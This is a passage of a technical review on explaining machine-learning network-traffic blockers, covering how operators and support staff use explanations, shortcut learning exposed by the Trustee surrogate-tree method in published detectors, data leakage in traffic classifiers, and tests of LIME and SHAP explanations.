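| Support staff | Why did it block this customer? | A local explanation |
| | Was the block a mistake? | Raw traffic and the customer's own account |

The engineer uses the global explanation to decide which kinds of traffic to test. If it shows that the model relies heavily on upload size, the engineer can measure the false positive rate on backups and video uploads separately. Software can't interpret the explanation alone. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026), which draws on studies with network traffic experts, concludes that people can judge an explanation only by relating it to what they know about protocols and applications. Reliance on a port number might be sensible in one case and a shortcut in another. One way to get a global explanation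 is to train a small surrogate tree, as the Trustee method of Jacobs and colleagues does.

On-call operators mostly need explanations that help them act. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026), a survey of models that forecast network performance, argues that the basic purpose of explanation in networking is to enable action. It recommends uncertainty estimates, likely causes narrowed to a place or time, and what-if analysis. For a blocking model, a what-if analysis might show how many current blocks would disappear if its threshold rose from 0.95 to 0.99. A manager interviewed by Mink and colleagues wanted a tool to list which addresses to block during an intrusion, but warned that specific advice is riskier than a general explanation.

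Support staff have to give a reason to someone who may be losing money, and even experienced people find this difficult. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six past cases from their own systems. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each was a real threat and explain why in writing, using their everyday tools. They got 60 of 72 decisions right (83%), but of the 57 explanations they gave for correct decisions, 22 (39%) were valid.

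In one case, the system had blocked harmless Wi-Fi traffic. Nine analysts recognised the alarm as false, but only three could properly explain it. Common faults were repeating the alarm's name or pasting in the tool's output. One explanation said there was no problem because the system had prevented the action, which would not reassure a customer whose legitimate traffic had been blocked.

Grading such answers takes judgement, and Moosmann and colleagues list one of the six cases as a false alarm but call it a true alarm in a footnote. Leaving that case out barely changes the results, with 85% of decisions right and valid explanations for 39% of those. Participants often blamed missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database. They did best on a routine security scan, which all 12 identified and eight explained, helped by a database entry for the scanning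 machine. A support desk might therefore benefit more from a good inventory of machines and services than from a more elaborate explanation of the model.

### One blocked upload

Suppose a dental clinic sends its X-rays to an online archive every night. After the archive company moves to new servers, the clinic's computer uploads 6 gigabytes at two in the morning over an encrypted connection to an address it has never contacted. The operator's model is meant to catch thieves copying data out of customers' networks. It scores the finished flow at 0.97, and the filter drops all further traffic from the clinic to that address.

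At 2:20, a monitor warns the on-call operator that blocks on large uploads have jumped. The block log lists 60 customers, most of them clinics, all sending to the same small group of addresses. They might share a legitimate service, or the same malicious program might have infected them all. A local explanation wouldn't settle this, because it would cite a large upload to a new destination in either case. The addresses are publicly registered to a medical archive company, and a colleague confirms the move with the company's night desk. The operator then lifts the block for those addresses and leaves the model's other blocks in place.

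If nobody at the archive had answered, the choice would have been harder. Lifting the block might have let stolen patient records out, while keeping it would have delayed 60 backups by a few hours. Keeping the block until morning would have been sensible. The operator can make that comparison without knowing how the model works.

At nine, the clinic calls to ask why its backup failed. The local explanation is now useful, provided it is faithful to the model, which engineers have to test separately. The support agent can say, "Our system stopped your upload because it was very large and went to a server your computer hadn't used before." The clinic can answer that its archive has moved, which the agent can check. If the agent had given only a risk score of 0.97, the clinic would have had nothing to respond to. The agent can also see that the on-call operator has already lifted the block, so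 the clinic can run the backup again.

Later that week, the engineer who approved the model reviews the incident. The overall false positive rate is very low, at 60 wrong blocks among 100 million legitimate flows a day, or 0.00006%. But the model blocked every customer of this archive who tried to upload that night. A global explanation shows that the combination of upload size and a new destination drives most of the model's blocks on large transfers, so the same thing should happen whenever a popular backup service moves. The engineer finds three earlier moves in stored flow records, runs the model on them and counts the wrong blocks. If the model fails there too, the engineer can retrain it or have it raise alerts on large uploads instead of blocking them.

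### Do explanations make people trust a model?

A missing or implausible explanation can probably make practitioners reluctant to trust a tool. One developer told Mink and colleagues that security is too sensitive for a product whose mistakes nobody can explain. An analyst in the Navy study became suspicious of the malware tool because it reported 100% confidence in every verdict.

It is less clear that operators accept a tool because they understand it. The Navy analysts mostly didn't understand Situ's scores and drew many false conclusions from them. Yet when Oesch and colleagues asked whether they would use Situ in their own jobs, every comment the researchers could classify was favourable. By Jacobs and colleagues' definition, these analysts were at least partway to trusting the tool, though without good grounds. Nyre-Yu and colleagues suspect that the incident handlers ignored the new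 chart because they already trusted the model.

Practitioners report that accuracy and control matter at least as much as explanations. Mink and colleagues interviewed six people who thought that learned tools should not work alone, and one manager wanted a human to be "the final button pusher". In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 18 of 20 respondents agreed that detection needs a person involved. They also report that most SOCs avoid automated responses that could disrupt the business, because false alarms have exhausted their trust. Such caution can also let attacks succeed. When attackers stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target in 2013, a security tool raised an alarm that nobody acted on, and staff had already switched off the function that would have deleted the malware automatically.

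The interviews don't show that accuracy matters more than explanation. Mink and colleagues found that ten people named effectiveness as a factor in choosing a tool and ten named usability, which includes being able to understand the tool's output. No one in these studies had to choose between an accurate model without explanations and a less accurate one with them.

Explanations could also make people trust a model too much. One engineer told Mink and colleagues that a wrong explanation might lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. Similarly, a support agent might accept a wrong block because the explanation sounds plausible. For example, "Large upload to an unknown server" sounds like data theft, and an agent with a queue of callers may not investigate further.

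The evidence that explanations increase misplaced trust is suggestive at best. Nyre-Yu and colleagues summarise an earlier spam-detection experiment whose participants didn't work in security. People often agreed with the model whatever its explanation showed, and the number of features shown made no significant difference. At the company, the handlers agreed with the model in 15 of the 16 escalated cases where it gave a definite verdict, but the model may well have been right in all 15. These results suggest that explanations don't reliably correct misplaced trust. To show that they increase it, researchers would have to give people cases the model is known to get wrong, and compare those who see an explanation with those who don't.

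Incident handlers who agree too readily with the model can also make it worse. The main model maintainer trusted the handlers' judgement more than the model's output, but the handlers tended to go along with the model. Retraining on their decisions could therefore reinforce the model's errors, as retraining on its own block log would. A support desk that closes complaints by reading out the model's reasons would create the same problem.

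Higher trust is a poor goal for an explanation, because a good explanation should lower the engineer's trust in a model that relies on a shortcut. The operator would learn more by checking whether staff with explanations reverse more wrong blocks, leave more correct blocks in place, and do both faster.

### Security analysts and network operators

None of these five studies tested how staff deal with a learned model that blocks traffic by itself. SOC analysts mainly decide whether something is an attack, and some can't act on what they decide. One analyst at a firm that monitors other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that the firm had no authority to shut down a customer's communications. A network operator has that authority and takes the blame when a service goes down.

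Network operators probably share analysts' dislike of false positives, and may well feel it more strongly. Nyre-Yu and colleagues explain that security systems err on the side of raising an alarm because undetected malware can be so expensive. Analysts object to the resulting false alarms even though these only waste their time, whereas a wrong block cuts off a user.

Analysts' need for context should carry over too, but it will be harder to meet. A company's own security team can ask a colleague what a server is for. An internet provider may have hundreds of thousands of customers and know little about their businesses, so its help desk would often have to get that information from the customer who is complaining.

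The finding that incident handlers rarely open explanations is the least likely to apply to network traffic, because those handlers could examine the suspicious file itself. An operator looking at an encrypted flow may have only its addresses, its timing and the measurements the model used, so an explanation based on those measurements covers much of the available evidence.

Research on networks offers some support for separating the roles. *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks* (2026) describes an engineer who inspects a model's decision because it looks odd, such as sending traffic over a path that seems congested, and notes that reading the usual explanations takes specialist knowledge. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* finds that explanations serve mainly as an interface between a model's developers and network analysts. This fits the experience at the company, where the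 maintainers were the ones who wanted the tool. But *From Data to Deployment* (2026), a review of research on optimising mobile networks, lists limited validation of explanations among the field's recurring weaknesses, along with a lack of evidence connecting models' decisions to measured effects on service.

An operator can fill part of this gap by adapting Moosmann and colleagues' exercise. It would take a few dozen past blocks, including some known mistakes, and half an hour of the on-call and support staff's time. Only half of the staff would see the model's explanations, but everyone would decide which blocks to lift and write the reason they would give the customer. If the group with explanations lifts fewer of the mistaken blocks, the operator should keep those explanations away from the help desk until someone has found out why.

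## Checking what the model has learned

The engineer who approves a model can't tell from its test score what the model relies on. A model can score almost perfectly by using a shortcut, a feature that separates the classes in the training data but is irrelevant to the real task. For example, if researchers launch every attack in their dataset from the same laptop, a model can get a perfect score by recognising the laptop. The shortcut works in the test because the test flows come from the same recordings as the training data, but it is useless on the operator's network and may cause the model to block legitimate traffic there.

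One way to look for shortcuts is to train a surrogate tree, a small, human-readable decision tree that imitates the black-box model. The tree's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the model's. Trustee, a method by Jacobs and colleagues, builds such trees from network security models.

### How Trustee builds a tree

Trustee needs a set of flows, usually the training data, and a way to send each flow to the model and get a verdict back. It doesn't need to see inside the model. An operator could therefore use it on a vendor's product, provided that the vendor allows this kind of querying. The procedure has six steps:

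1. Run the model on every flow and record its verdict. These verdicts replace the original labels, because the tree has to copy the model, including its mistakes.
2. Draw a random sample of the flows and train a tree on part of it.
3. Run the tree on the rest of the sample. Wherever the tree and the model disagree, add another copy of that flow to the data, with the model's verdict as its label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
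5. Prune this tree to its top *k* branches. A branch is a complete path from the first question to a verdict, so it reads as a rule. Trustee ranks the branches by how many flows each one classifies.
6. Repeat the whole procedure, compare the pruned trees with one another, and choose the one that agrees most often with the rest.

Jacobs and colleagues suggest starting with samples of 30% of the data, 50 trees in step 4, ten branches in step 5 and ten repetitions in step 6. With these settings, Trustee trains 500 trees to produce a single tree.

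To illustrate the third step, suppose a model flags large uploads only when they go to a new destination. The first tree might learn just to flag any upload over 5 gigabytes, so it would disagree with the model about every large upload to a familiar server. Trustee adds extra copies of those uploads to the data, so later samples contain more of them and a later tree is more likely to check the destination as well. For the most complicated model Jacobs and colleagues examined, this step made the trees about 20% smaller and raised fidelity by 2–3%. It made no difference for models that a very small tree could already copy.

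Trustee measures fidelity with the F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The F1 score is 1 if precision and recall are both perfect, and close to 0 if either one is close to 0. Researchers normally use it to compare a detector's verdicts with the true labels. To measure fidelity, they compare the tree's verdicts with the model's instead, so a tree can have perfect fidelity to a very bad detector.

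Pruning makes the tree readable but somewhat less faithful to the model. One of the trees had 899 nodes before pruning, too many for a person to follow. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the branches that classify few flows mostly reflect quirks of the training data, and that an engineer can safely ignore them when explaining the model's main decisions. That may be true, but wrong blocks are also rare, so pruning could remove the branches that would explain them.

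### How to read the tree

Trustee's trust report shows the tree, the features it uses and the share of flows that follows each branch. The engineer first looks at how many features the tree needs. If three or four are enough to classify almost all the traffic, the model has often found a shortcut. The task may also just be easy, in which case the operator can write a rule instead of using the model.

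The next check is to remove the most important feature, retrain the black-box model and build a new tree. If accuracy hardly changes, the retrained model is using other features in its place. Jacobs and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the data contain several accidental correlations. This isn't conclusive, because features that genuinely indicate an attack can be redundant too. In a flood, the packet count, byte count and packet rate all rise together, so a detector could still work with any one of them removed.

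The engineer also plots the values of each important feature and compares them with those in traffic from a working network. If the values for all the attacks fall within a narrow range, the attacks may come from one tool with one configuration. A model trained on them may fail on out-of-distribution traffic, which differs in kind from its training data.

Trustee leaves all of these judgements to someone who knows the protocols.

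### Four detectors with excellent scores

Jacobs and colleagues used Trustee on published models whose code and data they could obtain, and described four cases in detail.

The first model detects traffic from virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry a user's traffic through an encrypted tunnel. It is a neural network that reads the first 784 bytes of each recorded session, and its developers reported precision and detection rates of at least 99.9%. Trustee reproduced all of the model's test decisions with a decision tree that uses only three of those bytes, numbers 43, 47 and 49.

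None of the tree's three questions has anything to do with VPNs. The recordings of ordinary traffic included Ethernet headers, which hold the hardware addresses of machines on the local network, while about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked them. The same byte position therefore held different information in the two classes. In most VPN recordings, byte 49 was a protocol number, either 6 or 17. In ordinary recordings, it was part of a hardware address and usually larger than 17. The tree needed its other two questions partly because two machines happened to have small numbers at that point in their addresses. An operator who records all traffic in one format would not have this difference.

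The second model is used to detect Heartbleed, an attack on a flaw in encryption software. The attacker sends a server a short message but overstates its length, and the server sends back the stated amount of data, including private data from its memory. The model is a random forest trained on CIC-IDS-2017, a popular public dataset with 13 kinds of attack. It scored perfectly on Heartbleed, though the test data held as few as three Heartbleed samples.

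The tree identified these attacks by the largest packet that the server sent. When Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets identified the attacks almost as well, because whoever recorded them had left the connections open between messages. The researchers then launched 1,000 new attacks with the same tool, closing each connection once the server had leaked its data, and the random forest caught none of them.

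The tree also gives reason to worry that the forest might block legitimate traffic. The tree labels most traffic to port 22, which administrators use for remote logins, as password guessing. The forest may make finer distinctions than this small tree, but an engineer would want to test it on ordinary remote logins before letting it block anything.

The third model, nPrintML, classifies attacks from the individual bits of packet headers. It uses 896 bits from each of a flow's first five packets, or 4,480 features. Its F1 score on CIC-IDS-2017 was 0.999. The tree showed that it separated attacks from legitimate traffic mainly by "time to live", a counter that each router along the way lowers by one. The dataset's creators launched the attacks from outside their network and generated the legitimate traffic inside it, so the counter revealed where a packet came from. Different operating systems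 also start the counter at different values, which identified the Windows machine behind one kind of flood attack.

Jacobs and colleagues removed these bits and then other important ones, retraining the model each time. It still scored 0.990 with only the bits of one optional header field left.

They then tested nPrintML on about 4,000 flows from their campus network, split roughly equally between denial-of-service attempts, port scans (in which someone probes a machine for open services) and legitimate traffic. Its average F1 score was 0.282. It recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows and 14% of the port scans. Most scans in the training data consisted of a single packet. The model had apparently learned to identify scans by the lack of a second packet, but most scans on the campus network had one.

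The model recognised only 80.6% of the legitimate flows as legitimate and flagged the other 19.4%. At that rate, on the example network with 100 million legitimate flows a day, an operator who blocked everything the model flagged would wrongly block about 19 million flows a day.

The campus labels are less reliable than they appear from these figures. They came from Suricata, a program that detects attacks mainly with hand-written rules, and the researchers counted a flow as legitimate if it triggered no alert. Some flows that nPrintML flagged could be attacks that Suricata missed, and some of Suricata's alerts could be false. Still, Suricata would have to be wrong very often to account for a false positive rate of 19%.

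The fourth model, Kitsune, learns what normal traffic looks like and gives each packet an anomaly score. Jacobs and colleagues examined how it detects Mirai, malicious software that takes over internet-connected devices such as cameras. The test recording covered nine devices over two hours, with about 120,000 packets from before the attack and 640,000 from after it began. A tree with three branches, which relied on how many packets each device had sent recently, matched Kitsune's scores well (a fidelity of 0.94, on a measure suited to numerical scores).

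To check this, the researchers spread out the infected devices' scanning packets to keep the rate within limits such as 10 to 50 packets a second. Kitsune's scores for the attack then fell to the level of normal traffic. They note that *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2022) found that a simple statistical test performed about as well as Kitsune on this recording.

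High traffic volume is reasonable evidence of a flood, so Kitsune's reliance on it makes more sense than the VPN model's reliance on hardware addresses. But Kitsune would miss an infection that produces little traffic, and it might flag a camera for uploading a day's video after a power cut. Jacobs and colleagues don't claim that Kitsune would fail at other tasks if it had representative training data.

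### How a faithful tree can mislead

The VPN tree matched the model on every test flow, so changing its three bytes should have ruined the model's results. Jacobs and colleagues changed those bytes in the VPN recordings to resemble ordinary traffic. According to the tree, the model would now get every VPN recording wrong. Instead, its score stayed the same, and it fell only when they changed many more bytes:

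| Bytes changed | Model's average F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The missing Ethernet headers had shifted dozens of bytes, any of which could reveal the recording format. The model had learned to use many of these bytes, but the tree needed only a few to reproduce the model's decisions. The tree correctly showed that the model used the recording format as a shortcut, but it misidentified which bytes mattered, so removing only those three bytes would not have fixed the problem.

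Something similar seems to have happened with Heartbleed. The 1,000 new attacks resembled the old ones in packet size, so the tree's first rule, about the server's largest packet, should have caught them, but the random forest missed them all. Fidelity measures how well the tree copies the model on a particular set of data, so the two may still disagree on new kinds of traffic.

The choice of sample can also change the tree. Jacobs and colleagues ran Trustee 50 times on the Heartbleed model without the final comparison between trees. Most of the trees agreed closely, but a few matched the others on only about 80% of decisions. An engineer who ran this version once could have got one of those few. The final comparison makes this unlikely, though it can't reveal a mistake that all the trees share.

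A surrogate tree can also have high fidelity yet reproduce none of the model's wrong blocks. Suppose a model examines a million flows and flags 11,000, of which 10,000 are attacks and 1,000 are legitimate calls from one video-calling program. The tree flags the same 10,000 attacks but lets the calls through. It agrees with the model on 999,000 flows, or 99.9%, but can't show why the model blocks the calls. The F1 score for flagged traffic is only slightly more informative. The tree's precision is 100% and its detection rate is 10,000 out of 11,000, or 91%, which gives an F1 score of 0.95.

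Pruning makes such an omission more likely, because a branch that covers 0.1% of the traffic will rarely be among the top ten. Adding copies of rare attacks, as Jacobs and colleagues did to balance the Heartbleed data, wouldn't help either, because the video calls are legitimate flows and the sample contains 989,000 others.

An engineer should therefore measure fidelity separately on the flows that the model flags and on the flagged flows known to be legitimate. In this example, the tree matches the model on 91% of the flagged flows but on none of the legitimate ones among them. The engineer could then train another tree on the flagged flows alone to separate correct blocks from wrong ones, which would probably lead to the video-calling program. This only works if somebody has established which of the flagged flows were legitimate.

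Altering traffic to test a suspicion can produce results that are hard to interpret. When Jacobs and colleagues slowed down the Mirai attack, Kitsune also gave some normal packets unusually high scores, probably because its features combine normal and attack packets from the same period. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) warns that changing a field only in the test data gives the model a form of input that was absent from its training data. Accuracy may then fall because the model relied on the field, or only because the input is unfamiliar. The engineer can find out more by making the same change in the training data and retraining the model. If accuracy recovers, the model can do the task another way, though that may also be a shortcut.

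A confirmed shortcut is a good reason not to let a model block traffic. But a tree that looks sensible is only weak evidence that the model is sound, because the engineer sees just a few branches, on one set of data, and may not recognise every shortcut. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that while one confirmed fault proves a model is untrustworthy in their sense, proving that an arbitrary black-box model has no such faults is an unsolved problem.

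### Where the shortcuts come from

In all four cases, the fault was in the data before anyone trained a model. The people who made the VPN dataset recorded its two classes in different formats, and the Heartbleed attacks all followed one pattern. In CIC-IDS-2017, the attackers were outside the network and the ordinary users were inside. The Mirai recording came from a small test network where the attack produced far more traffic than anything else.

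Some public datasets used to train classifiers for encrypted traffic may also be mostly unencrypted. *SoK* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of these classifiers, counted 98.9% of the sessions in the VPN dataset as unencrypted, along with 94.7% in a malware dataset and 89.3% in one meant to represent Tor, an anonymity network. The check looked for three common encryption protocols, so it may have counted some sessions with other kinds of encryption as unencrypted. Even so, a classifier trained on these datasets may have learned to read plain text that modern traffic would not contain.

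Some shortcuts arise from how researchers divide the data into training and test sets. Packets from the same connection carry numbers that identify it. A TCP connection, for example, starts its sequence numbers at a random value and raises them as data flows, so two packets with nearby sequence numbers probably belong together. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the model can match them and repeat the label it learned. This shortcut does not work on a live network, where the connections were not in the training data.

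Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, measured how much this matters. They tested several neural networks that adapt the methods of language and image models to network traffic. One of them, ET-BERT, had to work out which of 120 websites an encrypted packet came from:

| How the researchers divided the data | Sequence numbers and timestamps | ET-BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
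| Packet by packet | Left in | 97.4% |
| Packet by packet | Scrambled in the test data only | 19.5% |
| Packet by packet | Removed from both training and test data | 52.2% |
| Whole flows kept together | Left in | 28.0% |

The second and third rows support the warning about changing only the test data. ET-BERT's accuracy fell by 78 percentage points when the numbers were scrambled only in the test data, but by 45 points when the model was also trained without them. Both falls confirm that it relied on those numbers, and the smaller one is the better estimate of how much it needed them. An accuracy of 28% is far better than guessing, which would be right less than 1% of the time.

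Zhao and colleagues also used random values to replace everything ET-BERT had learned in its first round of training, which was meant to teach it the general structure of network traffic. After the usual second round on labelled packets, the model scored 97.1% with the packet-by-packet division, almost the same as before. The high score is therefore not evidence that the first round taught it anything useful.

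These results don't mean such models can't classify traffic. When Zhao and colleagues gave them several packets from each flow, kept whole flows together and trained all parts of the models on the labelled data, accuracy on the website task ranged from 55% to 91%.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested ET-BERT and another model, YaTC, by a different method on more modern traffic. They removed or scrambled suspicious fields and retrained the models each time, running 348 experiments. With their developers' proposed preparation methods, the models averaged 91% and 93% accuracy across ten classes. After the researchers scrambled the fields that could identify a machine, a connection or the time of recording, accuracy fell to 59% and 68%.

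In two further tests, the models received only the encrypted contents of packets, and then random bytes of the same length instead. The results hardly changed. ET-BERT performed close to chance in both tests, while YaTC did somewhat better, apparently because it could use the length of the contents. These results are expected if the encryption works, and they contradict claims that such models can find patterns in encrypted data.

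Most of these tests involved identifying the application or website that produced the traffic. On a simpler task, separating malware from ordinary programs, all six models that Zhao and colleagues tested scored at least 97.6%, even with whole flows kept together. These scores may overstate how well the models recognise malware, because the malware in this dataset ran in controlled environments, and its traffic may also differ from the ordinary traffic in where or how it was recorded. Keeping flows together wouldn't remove that difference. Checking whether it affects the scores requires a test on other machines, at other times and preferably on another network.

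### Repairing the data and the model

The easiest check is to examine the data before training. An engineer can tabulate the values of each header field for attacks and for legitimate traffic, then look for a technical reason wherever the two differ sharply. This would have exposed the missing Ethernet headers and the time-to-live values without training a model. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) develops statistical criteria for finding such fields in encrypted traffic. It gives the example of TCP timestamps, which can identify particular mobile apps in one dataset but become useless when a device randomises them or turns them off.

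The engineer then has to decide which fields to remove. Wickramasinghe and colleagues advise against using hardware addresses, IP addresses or ports, and recommend removing or scrambling sequence numbers and timestamps. Zhao and colleagues say that whether to use addresses depends on the purpose, since a model that uses them may work well in one place and poorly elsewhere. Removing addresses can greatly reduce a model's performance. In the website task, the F1 score of a random forest with features chosen by networking experts fell from 78% to 39% when IP addresses were removed.

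There is a good case for leaving addresses out of a blocking model's inputs. A model that learns that an address is malicious may keep blocking it after another company leases it, as happened with Italy's anti-piracy blocks. An operator who wants to block known bad addresses can keep them on a separate list, where staff can see each entry and give it an expiry date.

When the data contain many shortcuts, removing fields isn't enough, and the engineer needs new data. nPrintML, for example, still scored 0.990 with only one header field left. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023), three of whose four authors also worked on Trustee, describes how to combine examining a model with collecting data. Engineers train a model, use an explanation method to find out what it relies on, trace any fault to the data, and collect new data without the fault. They then retrain the model and examine it again. The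 netUnicorn platform lets them run the same data-collection task in different networks.

For Heartbleed, this might mean recording attacks that close the connection at different points, with different packet sizes, against several kinds of server. The engineer would also need legitimate connections that share the suspicious features, such as long sessions in which a server sends large packets. Without these, the retrained model might catch more attacks only by blocking more legitimate traffic.

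An operator can easily record plenty of legitimate traffic but usually has few attacks. Adding attacks from a public dataset creates a new shortcut, because all the attacks then come from one network and all the legitimate traffic from another. The model can learn to tell the networks apart, as nPrintML did when the attackers were outside the network and the users inside. It is safer to run attack tools against test machines on the operator's own network, so that both classes pass through the same equipment. Some of the legitimate traffic should also come from the machines that launch the attacks.

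After retraining, the engineer should test the model on flows from machines and periods that were not in the training data, and compare it with something simpler. When Zhao and colleagues kept whole flows together, their random forest beat the neural networks at classifying single packets in the hardest tasks. The slowest network took up to about 2,000 times as long to classify traffic. If a simpler model does as well, it will be faster and often easier to inspect. A repaired model that passes these tests is ready for a trial on live traffic, but it should not be allowed to block traffic yet.

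### How common are these faults?

In January 2025, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues argued in *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* that networking research has a credibility crisis. They call a model credible if it works in new settings and people understand how it makes decisions and can predict when it will fail. They examined nine trained models from eight papers published between 2017 and 2023. All nine had F1 scores close to 1 and could be reproduced from the original code and data. They concluded that none was credible, and traced every fault to how the training data was collected, generated, represented or used.

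The result of nine failures out of nine isn't an estimate for the whole field. The article is an editorial and was not peer reviewed. It describes its search as informal and ad hoc, and it covers papers chosen for their nearly perfect scores, which are the most likely to involve shortcuts. It also relies on its authors' own tool, Trustee, to judge the models.

Seven of the nine models had appeared in the 2022 Trustee paper, so the editorial adds only ET-BERT and YaTC. Jacobs and colleagues had described the faults in three of those seven as only "potential" or "likely", but the editorial says that the authors could pinpoint the problem in every case. It refers readers to earlier papers for the details.

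Two groups independent of Trustee and its authors, Wickramasinghe et al. and Zhao et al., also found that the two added models, ET-BERT and YaTC, owed much of their success to shortcuts. They found this by changing and re-dividing the data rather than by reading surrogate trees. Zhao et al. accept the editorial's diagnosis and add that models which first learn from unlabelled traffic could in principle offer a solution, but that poor testing leads to the same faults. As further evidence, they cite Arp et al.'s review of a decade of papers from leading security conferences, which found that such pitfalls were widespread and could produce unrealistic results.

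Willinger and colleagues want journals and conferences to reject papers that report only a high score on a random part of the training dataset. Researchers would have to show that their models don't depend on shortcuts, accidental correlations or a narrow set of examples. Willinger and colleagues concede that this puts the burden of proof on the people who build the models, and think it belongs there. An operator buying a detector can take the same position and ask the vendor which networks the training data came from, how the vendor divided them for testing, and how many legitimate flows the model flagged on a network that wasn't in the training data.

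## Testing explanations of single decisions

When the dental clinic calls about its blocked upload, the support agent needs a local explanation, usually a short list of features with a number for how much each one raised or lowered the score. A separate program calculates this list, which can misrepresent how the model reached its score. Engineers therefore have to test the explanations as well as the detector.

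### How software calculates the reasons

One common program, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), only needs to be able to query the model. It makes a few hundred altered copies of the flow, collects the model's score for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, describe this as choosing the weighted sum g that minimises:

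Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the model's score for it, and π(z) is larger for copies that closely resemble the original. The weights in g are the explanation. If upload size has a large weight, changing it moves the score a lot for flows like this one.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The features are the players and the score is the payout. Suppose the clinic's model uses three features: the size of the upload, whether the destination is new, and the time of day. The comparison is a small daytime upload to a familiar server, which scores 0.01. The model gives these scores as the features change to match the clinic's upload:

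| Features that match the clinic's upload | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01 |
| Time | 0.01 |
| Destination | 0.07 |
| Destination and time | 0.07 |
| Size | 0.13 |
| Size and time | 0.19 |
| Size and destination | 0.91 |
| All three | 0.97 |

SHAP adds the features one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and averages how much the score rises when each feature arrives. Size adds 0.12 when it comes first (two orders), 0.84 when it follows only the destination, 0.18 when it follows only the time, and 0.90 when it comes last (two orders). Its share is:

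(2 × 0.12 + 0.84 + 0.18 + 2 × 0.90) / 6 = 0.51

The same calculation gives 0.42 for the destination and 0.03 for the time. The shares and the starting score of 0.01 add up to 0.97.

These three numbers don't show that size and destination have little effect separately. A large upload to a familiar server would have gone through. The time of day also mattered more than its share suggests, because SHAP divides up the score, and a feature with a tiny share can still push a flow over the blocking threshold. If that threshold is 0.95, the same upload would have passed in the afternoon with a score of 0.91. An agent who wants to tell the clinic how to avoid another block needs a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a small change that would have reversed the decision.

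Three features have eight combinations, but 30 have more than a billion, so SHAP normally estimates each feature's share from a sample of combinations. Three other methods need access to a neural network's internals, so an operator who has bought a closed product usually can't use them. Integrated Gradients gradually changes a neutral input into the real one and adds up how strongly the score responds to each feature. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) work backwards from the score through the network's layers.

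### When features rise and fall together

Many traffic features are correlated, such as packet rate and byte rate, which are both high in a flood. Suppose a detector adds 0.60 to the score if either rate is high, and 0.35 if all the packets are the same size. A flood with high rates and uniform packets scores 0.95. SHAP splits the 0.60 equally between the two rates, giving each 0.30, so uniform packet size ranks first with 0.35. An analyst would conclude that packet size mattered most, although traffic volume contributed almost twice as much. Treating the two rates as a single feature would correct this.

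Correlation also makes SHAP and LIME query the model about flows that can't exist. To separate the effects of packet count and byte count, SHAP may combine the bytes of a 6-gigabyte upload with the packet count of a short message. The version of LIME that Warnecke and colleagues describe makes copies of a flow with random features set to zero, which could produce a 6-gigabyte upload containing no packets. A neural network has learned nothing about such flows, so its scores for them may be largely accidental, yet those scores help determine the explanation.

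The software could instead fill in missing values from real flows that share the known ones, but this can assign importance to a feature the model never uses. Suppose a model ignores packet count and raises its score by 0.90 for a high byte count. In real traffic, a high packet count nearly always comes with a high byte count, so SHAP would give each of them about 0.45. Engineers need to know which method their software uses before they interpret a ranking.

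Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, object to LIME's assumptions that features are independent and that the boundary between the model's two verdicts is roughly straight near the input. Their method mixes several weighted sums to follow a curved boundary. It also penalises differences between the weights of neighbouring features, so that they count as a group. They designed it for security tasks such as analysing program code, where neighbouring bytes belong together. The columns of a flow record have no natural order, so this grouping suits raw packet bytes better than flow features.

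### Tests that an explanation should pass

The most important test checks whether the features listed in an explanation drove the decision. The engineer sets the top feature to a neutral value, reruns the model and records the score, then repeats this with the top two features, the top three and so on. If the explanation is accurate, the score should fall quickly. Warnecke and colleagues ran this test on four detectors, two for malicious Android apps, one for malicious PDF files and one for flaws in source code. For each result, they measured the area under the curve of falling scores, where lower is better. Averaged over the four detectors, the area was 0.43 for Integrated Gradients, 0.45 for LRP, 0.58 for LIME, 0.70 for LEMNA and 0.82 for SHAP.

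Warnecke and colleagues found that LEMNA did worse than LIME on every detector, including one modelled on the PDF detector of Guo and colleagues, who had reported that LEMNA beat existing methods by a wide margin. Some of the difference may be because Warnecke and colleagues used their own implementation of LEMNA.

A typical value from ordinary traffic is usually a safer neutral value than zero. The engineer has to remove correlated features together, because in the flood example the score stays at 0.95 if only the packet rate returns to normal. Removing the same number of features at random is also a useful check. If the score falls just as fast, the model may only be reacting to damaged input.

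A second test is to explain the same flow several times. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA use random samples, so their explanations can change from run to run. The engineer counts how many of the top ten features two runs share and divides by ten. Warnecke and colleagues show two LEMNA runs on one PDF file. Some of the most important features in the first run had very little importance in the second. Using more samples usually makes the runs more consistent. Fixing the random seed makes them identical but doesn't make the explanation more accurate.

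Similar flows should also get similar explanations. If two clinics are blocked while uploading 6.0 and 6.1 gigabytes to the same new archive, the support desk shouldn't blame size in one case and time of day in the other. To test this, the engineer makes small changes to a flow that don't change the verdict, explains each version, and records the largest change in the explanation. A method that gives the same explanation for every flow would get a perfect score, so this test is useful only alongside the removal test.

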